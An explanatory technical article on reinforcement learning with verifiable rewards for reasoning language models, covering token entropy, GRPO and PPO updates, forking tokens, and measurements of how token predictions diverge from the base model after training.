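# Forking tokens, entropy collapse and what reinforcement learning changes in reasoning models

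## Token entropy and reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a version of the existing method of learning from human preferences, in which a verification function replaced the learned model of what people prefer. RLVR became prominent with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the company DeepSeek applied it to a model that had only been pretrained. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues,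 2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way of improving reasoning in language models.

Despite this large gain, researchers who compare the model token by token before and after training find that most of its predictions barely change. The changes are concentrated at a small share of positions, many of them positions where the starting model was already uncertain. Without countermeasures, the model's overall uncertainty also falls sharply during training. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR only makes existing behavior more or less frequent or can also create new behavior. The dispute centers on a few quantities that need exact definitions.

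### The next token and its entropy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_j$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

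These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A sampling program draws one token from it at random, appends the token to the text and runs the model again. Because the draws are random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, and RLVR depends on that variation.

$T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and close to zero the program always picks the top one. If four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at $T = 1$, they have about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 at $T = 0.5$, and about 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16 at $T = 2$.

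A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It can already write a chain of thought (intermediate steps before the final answer), though often a poor one. In the experiment that produced the AIME gain above, DeepSeek started from a base model and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked examples.

Token entropy measures how widely the next-token distribution spreads at one position. For position $t$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens it is

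$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06 nats, most of it from the unlikely token. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 1.28 nats, close to the 1.39 for four equally likely tokens. Entropy also depends on temperature. At $T = 0.5$, the second distribution has an entropy of about 1.08 nats, so two entropies are comparable only if they were measured at the same temperature.

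Token entropy is a property of a position in a text, because it depends on the whole distribution from which the token was sampled. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit, since "the entropy of a token" is only a convenient shorthand. The digit 4 is nearly certain after "2 + 2 =" and far from certain after "let x =". Entropy also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. If one model writes a text and a second computes the probabilities at each position, the entropy measures the second model's uncertainty about the first model's text. High entropy does not establish that a choice matters. If two synonyms each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, even though choosing one over the other makes little difference to the meaning.

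Policy entropy is the average. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here the policy is the model and the actions are tokens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, compute it by letting the model answer prompts from its training set and averaging token entropy over each answer and then over the prompts:

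$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $|y|$ the number of tokens in the answer $y$. An average of this kind hides a lot. If four positions in five look like the 0.99 case above and the fifth looks like the four-way split, policy entropy comes out at about 0.30 nats, a value that describes none of the positions. Real text is lopsided in roughly this way, with a minority of uncertain tokens among many near-certain ones, so a fall in policy entropy does not by itself reveal which positions became more certain.

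### One training update

An RLVR update begins with a batch of problems. DeepSeek used 32 at a time and sampled 16 answers to each at temperature 1, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer at first and twice that later. A rule then scores every answer. For mathematics it compares the final result, which the model has to put in a fixed format such as a box, with the known solution; for programming it compiles the code and runs tests. The rule ignores whether the reasoning that led to the answer was sound. (DeepSeek added a smaller requirement, a reward for enclosing the reasoning in the right tags.)

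The scores then become advantages, which express how much better an answer did than the others to the same problem. The most common formula belongs to Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. The advantages do depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation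 changes them to +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) points out this kind of dependence. A correct answer also gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the seven wrong answers get −0.38 each.

When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Larger groups make this less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than related methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing each answer with the others in its group.

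Now comes the change to the model. The algorithm gives every token in an answer the same advantage and moves the model's parameters $\theta$ along

$$\sum_{t} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where $q$ is the problem, $o_{i,t}$ the token at position $t$ of answer $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ the tokens before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which the probability of that token rises fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters along it, a negative one moves them against it. The sum over tokens is no extra assumption: the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is their sum. One qualification concerns length. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, and a token in a 5,000-token answer then counts a tenth as much as one in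 a 500-token answer. Within a single answer the weights are equal either way.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, uses the same gradient with different text and coefficients. The text comes from human writers or a stronger model, and every token gets a coefficient of 1. *DeepSeekMath* compares this with GRPO, where the model under training generates the text and the reward determines the coefficients, which can be negative. Supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of a token that the base model would almost never produce, because the token is in the supplied text. RLVR can directly reinforce only tokens that appear in the model's own samples, though the probabilities of other tokens can still change as a side effect because all predictions share the same parameters.

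### Limits on each update

Sampling thousands of long answers is expensive, so trainers often take several gradient steps on the same batch. The further the model moves, the less the old samples represent it, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated steps without any restraint often led to destructively large changes. Their algorithm, PPO, follows the ratio between a token's new and old probability,

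$$r_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

and maximizes

$$\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

with $\varepsilon$ typically 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 by 1.2 and any below 0.8 by 0.8. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, and the push stops with it. For a negative advantage the push stops below 0.8. If a token has moved the wrong way, say a token from a correct answer that has become less likely, the minimum leaves the correcting push in place. Clipping removes an incentive and does not build a wall: updates meant for other tokens can still carry a probability past the limit.

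To compute advantages, PPO also trains a second network, the value function, which predicts from a partial answer how much reward will follow. This allows different tokens to have different advantages. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops the value network. *DeepSeekMath* explains that this network is typically about as large as the model itself and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward.

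*DAPO* (2025) shows that a limit on the ratio restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1, while a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit to 0.28, a change called clip-higher. This lifts the rare token's ceiling to 0.0128. The limit applies afresh to each new batch, so the gains compound. A token that hit its ceiling every time would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. DAPO's developers kept the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. DAPO also discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong and samples new ones until the batch is full.

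These settings are conventions, and results can depend on them. In the first reinforcement learning stage of the full R1 model, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10, which allows a token's probability to rise elevenfold before clipping applies. It reported that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

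### Divergence between two models

Clipping restrains one update. Many small updates can still add up to a model far from its starting point, and an optional penalty guards against that. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average surprise that a distribution $Q$ adds when the tokens in fact come from $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

The algorithm estimates this quantity between the current model and a frozen reference model, multiplies it by a coefficient and subtracts it from the objective. The coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. DAPO omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway, and Cui and colleagues set the coefficient to zero by default. Because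 the penalty is partly responsible for keeping a trained model near its base model, finding that the two are close is more informative when the run didn't use it.

KL divergence is awkward for comparing two finished models. It depends on the order of the two distributions, and it becomes infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to a token that $P$ can produce. That happens in practice, because samplers often cut off the unlikely tail of the distribution. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, therefore uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with their average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

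$$D_{\text{JS}}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no token in common. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. The JS divergence is about 0.10, which is the Qwen team's threshold between low and high divergence.

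### One reward, thousands of tokens

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which parts of an answer led to its reward, reports that an answer to a grade-school problem takes about 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct solution of 10,000 tokens has an advantage of +1.73, that value applies equally to the commas, the copied numbers, a false start that the model later abandoned and the step that solved the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as an open research problem, since a single final reward leaves it unclear which tokens were responsible for success or failure.

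Training spreads the reward for one outcome evenly over thousands of tokens, but it may not change the model's predictions for those tokens equally. It could shift thousands of predictions slightly, or overturn a few and leave nearly all the others unchanged.

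## Observation: which tokens are uncertain and which decide the answer

Most tokens in a written solution had no serious competitor when the model produced them. Others had several, but the final answer would have been the same whichever one the sampler drew. A few tokens, called forking tokens, send the solution toward a different answer. Some researchers look for them by changing a token and checking whether the final answers change. Others pick out the positions with the highest token entropy, which takes almost no extra compute because the model already computes the probabilities. Much of the work on RLVR relies on entropy but describes its results in terms of decisions, which is accurate only if the uncertain positions are also the ones that decide answers.

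### Forks found by resampling

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, define a forking token as one that leads to a very different outcome if the model samples a probable alternative in its place. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, works through one answer at a time:

1. The model writes an answer, choosing its most probable token at every step. This answer is the base path. The program records the leading candidates at each position and their probabilities.
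2. At each position, the program takes every candidate with a probability of at least 5% (ten at most), appends it to the base path up to that point and lets the model finish the answer 30 times.
3. A second language model reads off the final answers. Their weighted shares form the outcome distribution for candidate $w$ at position $t$, written $o_{t,w}$.
4. The program averages over the candidates, weighting each by its probability:

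$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x^*_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

where $x^*_{<t}$ is the base path before position $t$. If $o_t$ jumps from one position to the next, the token in between changed which answer the model was likely to reach. A statistical test for abrupt changes then separates jumps from gradual drift.

Bigelow and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 questions each. On six of the tasks, most answers had no detectable jump. The exception was joining the last letters of four names, where 63% of answers had at least one. The share was 43% for multiple-choice exam questions, 32% for questions that require chaining facts, 30% and 27% for two sets of mathematical word problems, 7% for short stories, and zero for a puzzle about coin flips.

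Some of the jumps that did occur were easy to understand. One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all continuations switched to Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of another year. In a physics problem, the model gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29% as the first digit of an acceleration, and the 9 led to the wrong option. Other jumps were odder. In one word problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add an unnecessary detail.

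The test for jumps covers only the path the model took. To cover the paths it could have taken, Bigelow and colleagues also combined, across the positions in each answer, the chances of drawing a token that would have shifted the outcome distribution by a large amount. (Their threshold was a distance of 0.6; going from an even split between two answers to 85–15 is a distance of about 0.5.) The estimated chance of reaching the end without drawing such a token averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. For the coin-flip puzzle, which had no jumps, it was still only 20%, because small chances at many positions add up.

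Analyzing one answer this way took about a million tokens, or $2 at GPT-3.5's prices. The cost grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, since an answer ten times as long has ten times as many positions and continuations ten times as long. This makes the method too expensive for routine use on solutions of 10,000 tokens.

It is also noisy. If half of all continuations lead to one answer, an estimate from 30 of them has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the curve jitters even where the underlying probability is constant. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 continuations per candidate for two questions to check how much of the jitter was real. The curves became smooth except at a few points, where they still changed sharply. The error shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected from pure sampling noise. The 2024 study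 had described GPT-3.5's behavior as far more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest, but some of that chaos was probably noise.

The *Forking Fast* method uses smoothness between forks to reduce the number of continuations needed. It splits the answer into segments at the suspected forks and pools the counts from neighboring positions within each segment. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, the smoothed estimate was as accurate as a raw estimate from 3.3 times as many continuations. At the largest forks, where savings would be most useful, smoothing did slightly worse than the raw data. Sampling every 16th token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks. The tests covered two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, but not long competition solutions.

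### Forks defined by entropy

Wang and colleagues use the same term for tokens that take much less computation to find. They had Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model rather than a base model, solve the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 at temperature 1, and computed the entropy at each of more than a million positions. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 nats at only 20%. For a choice between two tokens, 0.01 nats corresponds to a split of about 99.9 to 0.1, and 0.672 nats to about 60 to 40. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) likewise reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total.

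Wang and colleagues then averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. The highest averages belonged to words that connect steps of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose", "assume" and "given". Word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions had the lowest averages. They therefore call every token above the 0.672 cutoff a forking token, and they later trained models on forking tokens alone.

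The two definitions select very different numbers of tokens. A top-20% cutoff labels 2,000 of every 10,000 tokens as forks, regardless of their effect, while resampling typically finds few or no jumps in an answer. "High-entropy token" is therefore a safer name than "fork" for the tokens the cutoff selects.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their uncertain tokens behave like forks. They sampled from Qwen3-8B with one temperature at positions above the entropy cutoff and another everywhere else, and varied one while holding the other at 1. Lowering the temperature hurt AIME scores much more at the uncertain positions than at the confident ones. Raising it gave much better results at the uncertain positions than at the confident ones, where it could turn the output into nonsense.

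Part of this result follows from the arithmetic of temperature. Cooling a confident position changes almost nothing, since a token with a probability of 0.99 against a single rival only rises to 0.9999 at temperature 0.5. Heating it can change a lot. If the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 1,000 unsuitable tokens, the entropy is only 0.12 nats, but at temperature 2 the right token falls from 0.99 to 0.24. A model that samples like this at four positions in five will write nonsense, whether or not those positions are decisions. Cooling the uncertain positions also lowers scores, which is more informative because it shows that variety there is useful to the model. It doesn't show which of those positions matter, since the intervention changes the temperature at a fifth of all positions at once.

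### Synonyms and slips

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether two figures in company reports state the same fact, and found positions where the model's probability was split between "company" and "company's". These positions count as forks under an entropy cutoff, though both words lead to the same verdict.

Their remedy combines the two definitions. It takes the five positions with the highest entropy in an answer, substitutes each of the three most probable alternatives, and has the model write ten continuations from each. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations end in a different verdict. This takes 150 continuations per answer, far fewer than resampling at every position would need. In a model that had gone through RLVR without first imitating human explanations, many of the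 forking tokens were "but", "if" and "because". Some connectives therefore do change answers, as Wang and colleagues supposed. But the method doesn't generate fresh continuations from the original token as a control, so if the model is close to undecided on a yes-or-no question, a harmless synonym could also count as a fork. And because it tests only the most uncertain positions, it can't find a fork where the model was confident.

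A calculation shows how such forks arise. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, define the forking value $\nu$ of a position as the variance of the chance of success over the tokens the model might draw there. It splits into two factors:

$$\nu = C\kappa, \qquad C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2, \qquad \kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_K - Q_L)^2 \mid K \neq L\big]$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$, and $Q_k$ is the chance that the final answer is correct after the model writes that token. $K$ and $L$ are two independent draws from the next-token distribution. $C$ is the probability that they differ, and $\kappa$ measures how much the difference matters when they differ.

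At one position in a solution, the model is about to open a sentence with "So", "Thus", "Therefore" or "Hence". At another, it copies a digit from the problem.

| | Opening word | Copied digit |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.99 (right), 0.01 (wrong) |
| Token entropy | 1.28 nats | 0.06 nats |
| Chance of a correct answer | 60% after any of the four | 90% after the right digit, 0% after the wrong one |
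| $C$ | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| $\kappa$ | 0 | 0.405 |
| Forking value $\nu$ | 0 | 0.008 |

Wang and colleagues' cutoff selects the opening word, which has no effect on the answer, and passes over the digit, which can ruin it. The digit's forking value is nevertheless small, because the model so rarely gets it wrong. That is a general rule. Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$\nu \le C/2 \le C \le H$$

with $H$ the token entropy. Low entropy therefore guarantees that a position contributes little to the variation in the model's own results. High entropy guarantees nothing. Whether the copied digit is a fork depends on what the word is meant to capture. Replacing the digit changes the outcome completely. Sampling it again almost never does.

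Positions that each contribute little can together account for every failure. Suppose a solution contains 100 such digits and fails exactly when at least one of them is wrong. The model then succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Every failure begins at a position with an entropy of 0.06 nats, so a search among the uncertain tokens would find none of them. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the expected forking values along an answer add up to the variance of the reward, which is $V(1-V)$ for a success probability $V$. Here the total is 0.23, all of it from confident positions.

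Real solutions have both kinds of position. On Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhao and colleagues ranked the tokens of each answer by entropy and estimated both factors. $C$ fell steeply from the most uncertain tokens down, halving about every 11 percentage points of rank in correct answers and every 16 in wrong ones. $\kappa$ stayed roughly flat, except in the top 0.25% of tokens (the 25 most uncertain in a 10,000-token answer), where it was about six times as high. On average, then, entropy is a good guide to how often the model's draws differ but, outside that small group, a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Most of the variation in success comes from uncertain positions, because that is where draws differ. Since the flat $\kappa$ is an average, tokens at the same level of entropy could still include many synonyms and a few real forks.

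Two other experiments fit this mixed picture. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) describes a test in which a model restarted its solutions to MATH500 problems at different points. Restarting after large upward jumps in entropy produced 0.63 distinct final answers per restart, about 1.36 times the figure for points without such jumps. Uncertain positions therefore lead to modestly more varied answers. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) looks at tokens whose removal lowers a model's accuracy and finds them at every level of entropy. On MATH-500, the correlation between a token's importance and its entropy was below 0.07 in absolute value. Removing a token disrupts a solution more than sampling another plausible one, so this method also identifies tokens that the model needs but rarely gets wrong.

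### What the uncertain tokens are

Choosing an approach should matter more than choosing a phrase, so another way to check the entropy definition is to measure how many high-entropy tokens are involved in planning. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that ran the temperature experiment) count a token as planning if it belongs to a recurring strategic phrase, such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases, they took sequences of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped them by meaning and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but they made up less than 10% of that set.

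Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, report a result that looks more favorable. Before their main experiment, which swapped tokens between two models, they sorted the tokens that Qwen3-0.6B-Base wrote on six sets of math problems into planning and execution. They counted words on a keyword list, such as "first", "therefore", "suppose" and "wait", as planning, and numbers, operators and variables as execution. They left out everything else, including punctuation and most ordinary words. Planning tokens made up 1.89% of the sorted tokens overall and 15.75% of those in the most uncertain 1%, a share about eight times as large.

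These findings agree because planning tokens are rare. At Shen and colleagues' rate, 10,000 sorted tokens would include 189 planning tokens. The 100 most uncertain would contain about 16 planning tokens and 84 execution tokens, while a random hundred would contain about two planning tokens. A wider cutoff lowers the share further. Even if all 189 were in the top 30%, they would make up only 6% of those 3,000 tokens. The figure of "fewer than 10%" therefore reflects how rare planning tokens are more than how well entropy identifies them. Still, anyone who treats the top 20% or 30% as decisions is mostly looking at tokens that aren't planning.

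Both counts depend on word lists. Shen and colleagues' list includes "so" and "then", which often don't mark a decision. A model can also plan without using a listed word, as when it chooses which variable to eliminate without saying so. The enrichment also varies with the problems. Shen and colleagues found about fivefold enrichment on grade-school problems and twentyfold on AIME 2025, where planning words made up 35% of the most uncertain sorted tokens.

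Researchers disagree about what the remaining uncertain tokens are. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the top 5% in each solution are mainly words like "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", which matches Wang and colleagues' list. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to pick branching points on AIME problems, mostly finds variables, digits and operators. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues ranked tokens by their average entropy. A digit with low entropy at 95 positions and high entropy at five has a low average, so it is left off the list, even though a calculation may go wrong at those five positions.

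The choice of model matters too. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary into scaffolding (71 connectives plus formatting tokens) and content (everything else). If $s$ is the total probability of scaffolding at a position, its entropy is exactly

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

$H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether a scaffolding token comes next, $H^S$ the uncertainty about which scaffolding token it is if one does, and $H^C$ the uncertainty about the content if content comes next. A position between two thoughts can have high total entropy even when the next piece of content is nearly settled, because the model may or may not write a connective and could use any of several. In the paper's example, such a position has a content entropy of only 0.08 nats, yet its total entropy is higher than that of a position in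 the middle of a calculation, where content entropy is 16 times as high (1.34 nats).

Scaffolding accounted for up to 3% of the top-20% set in the older models GPT-2 and Pythia, 19–24% in general-purpose, coding and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and 26–41% in models with extra mathematical pretraining or training on a reasoning model's output. Connectives and formatting were therefore a minority of the uncertain tokens in every group. However, in one model of the last group, Papamichalis and Ruane found a substantial statistical link (0.81 nats of mutual information) between the connective and the first content token after it. Writing "wait" instead of "so" often changes what comes next, though not necessarily the answer.

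### Improbable words at confident positions

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tokens from Qwen3-14B-Base at the first step of RLVR training. The 1% of tokens at the most uncertain positions were mostly mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "times", and formatting such as line breaks. The 1% of tokens with the lowest probability often included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively".

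A model can sample an improbable token even where its entropy is low. Suppose it has finished a calculation and assigns probability 0.97 to a token that continues the solution, 0.02 to "Wait" and 0.01 to another token. The entropy is 0.15 nats, well below Wang and colleagues' cutoff. If the model samples "Wait", it may recheck the calculation and find a mistake. In a solution with 50 such positions, the chance of sampling "Wait" at least once is 64%. An analysis restricted to the top 20% of tokens by entropy would leave out these positions, even though the solution can branch there.

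Low probability does not identify forks any more reliably than high entropy does. The improbable tokens in Huang and colleagues' sample also included stray line breaks and other noise, and training became unstable when they protected all improbable tokens without filtering out the least likely ones. An improbable "Wait" may also lead to a recheck that only confirms what the model had already written. Testing whether the word changed the answer requires comparing continuations from that point with and without it.

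## Comparison: how far token predictions move from the base model

Entropy describes one model at a time, so finding out what RLVR changed requires comparing the base model with the RL model trained from it. Researchers feed the same finished text to both models and record each model's next-token distribution at every position. The preceding tokens are the same for both models, so any difference between the distributions comes from training. Answers that the models write separately can't be compared position by position, because after the first token on which they differ, the same position in each answer no longer follows the same text.

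### Whose text

The result depends on which model writes the text. *Sparse but Critical* uses the RL model's answers, which shows how the base model's predictions would have to change for it to write what the RL model writes. Akgül and colleagues use the base model's answers, which shows where the RL model would have departed from them. Suppose training has made the model follow each solution with a long check. The RL model's text contains the check, so the comparison covers every prediction inside it. If the base model writes the text and never starts a check, the comparison can register only the position where the RL model would have started one.

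The two choices also correspond to different mathematical quantities. Write $P$ for a model's distribution over whole answers and $\pi$ for its next-token distribution. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{RL}} \parallel P_{\text{base}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P_{\text{RL}}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \parallel \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}))\big]$$

The sum of the per-token KL divergences from the RL model to the base model, averaged over answers sampled from the RL model, equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. Reversing the per-token divergences and sampling from the base model gives the KL divergence in the other direction. The JS divergence follows a similar but more complicated rule.

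### Qwen2.5-32B before and after training

The main comparison in *Sparse but Critical* is between the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two RL models trained from it. One was trained with DAPO, and the other comes from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied GRPO to ten base models. Each RL model generated 32 answers to every AIME 2024 problem. The JS divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. DAPO uses no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why the DAPO model's predictions stayed close to the base model's.

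The SimpleRL model changed less, but it also improved less. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 8% to 26% with SimpleRL and to 45% with DAPO. The two runs also used different training problems and different limits on each update. To isolate one of these factors, the Qwen Pilot Team trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice on the same data, with the upper clipping limit at 0.2 and at 0.28. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged, though the largest changes were larger. (The reason lies in how clipping treats unlikely tokens, which the theory of these updates explains.)

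A large share of unchanged positions is partly to be expected. In the entropy measurements on Qwen3-8B, about half of all tokens in a solution were almost certain before the model wrote them. If two competent models both give the same token a probability of 99.9%, their divergence at that position is close to zero, however different their training was. The figures of 83% and 98% should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the same measurement after another kind of training.

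These figures also depend on how the samplers cut the distributions before the divergences were calculated. The samplers used a top-p of 0.7, keeping only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7. If the base model gives a token 0.75 and the RL model gives it 0.99, only that token survives in both, and the measured divergence is zero. Without the cut, it would be about 0.08 if there were one alternative token. The cut can also inflate the divergence. Suppose there are two candidates, and the base model gives the first 0.69 while the RL model gives it 0.71. The cut leaves both candidates in the base model's distribution but only one in the RL model's, which raises the divergence from 0.0002 to 0.12. The Qwen Pilot Team repeated the measurement on AIME 2025 with an estimate of the full distributions and again found almost all the change at a small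 share of positions, so the cut does not explain the sparsity, though it may affect the exact percentages.

On average, divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end. *Sparse but Critical* connects the early peak with the choice of an approach, and the late rise with the format of the final answer and the decision to stop. Individual answers varied a great deal, and isolated large changes could occur anywhere in the text.

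Tokens at high-divergence positions (above 0.1) included common function words, words related to reasoning and fragments of equations. Tokens at positions with divergence below 0.01 were mostly numerals and operators. Knowing which tokens are common in each group reveals little about the divergence at any one occurrence. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models' predictions were nearly the same at the vast majority of its occurrences.

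### Where the new first choices came from

A large divergence could mean that training promoted a token with almost no probability under the base model, or that it reordered tokens that were already likely. *Sparse but Critical* examines this at positions with a divergence above 0.1. At around 30% of them, the RL and base models had the same most probable token, and training had changed only its probability. The RL model's most probable token was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of these positions under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. When the Qwen Pilot Team compared each model's top two or more tokens, the SimpleRL lists shared over 80% of their tokens with the base model's on average, and the DAPO lists shared slightly fewer.

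Rank doesn't show how probable a token was, since the third most probable token may have a probability of 0.2 or 0.0001. The team therefore also recorded the probability of each new first choice under the base model. At high-divergence positions, about 5% of the RL model's first choices had a base probability below 0.01 under DAPO, compared with almost none under SimpleRL. In the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the looser clipping limit moved more of these improbable tokens to first place.

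If every position outside the 83% had a divergence above 0.1, the 5% rate under DAPO would give at most 85 of these promoted tokens in an answer of 10,000. The true number is lower, but a single promotion could change the answer. With a top-p of 0.7, the base model would almost never write these tokens, because they usually fall outside the set that the sampler keeps. *Sparse but Critical* describes the overall pattern as selection rather than invention, but allows that the rare promotions may matter for the gains.

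Even when training changes only a small share of token predictions, it can greatly change the probability of a whole answer. Suppose training raises one of two equally likely tokens from 0.5 to 0.9 at each of 100 positions. The KL divergence at each position, measured on the RL model's text, is 0.37 nats, so together they contribute 37 nats. A typical answer from the RL model is then about $e^{37}$, or $10^{16}$, times as probable under the RL model as under the base model. The base model would practically never write such an answer verbatim, but it isn't $10^{16}$ times less likely to solve the problem, because it can reach the same result in other words.

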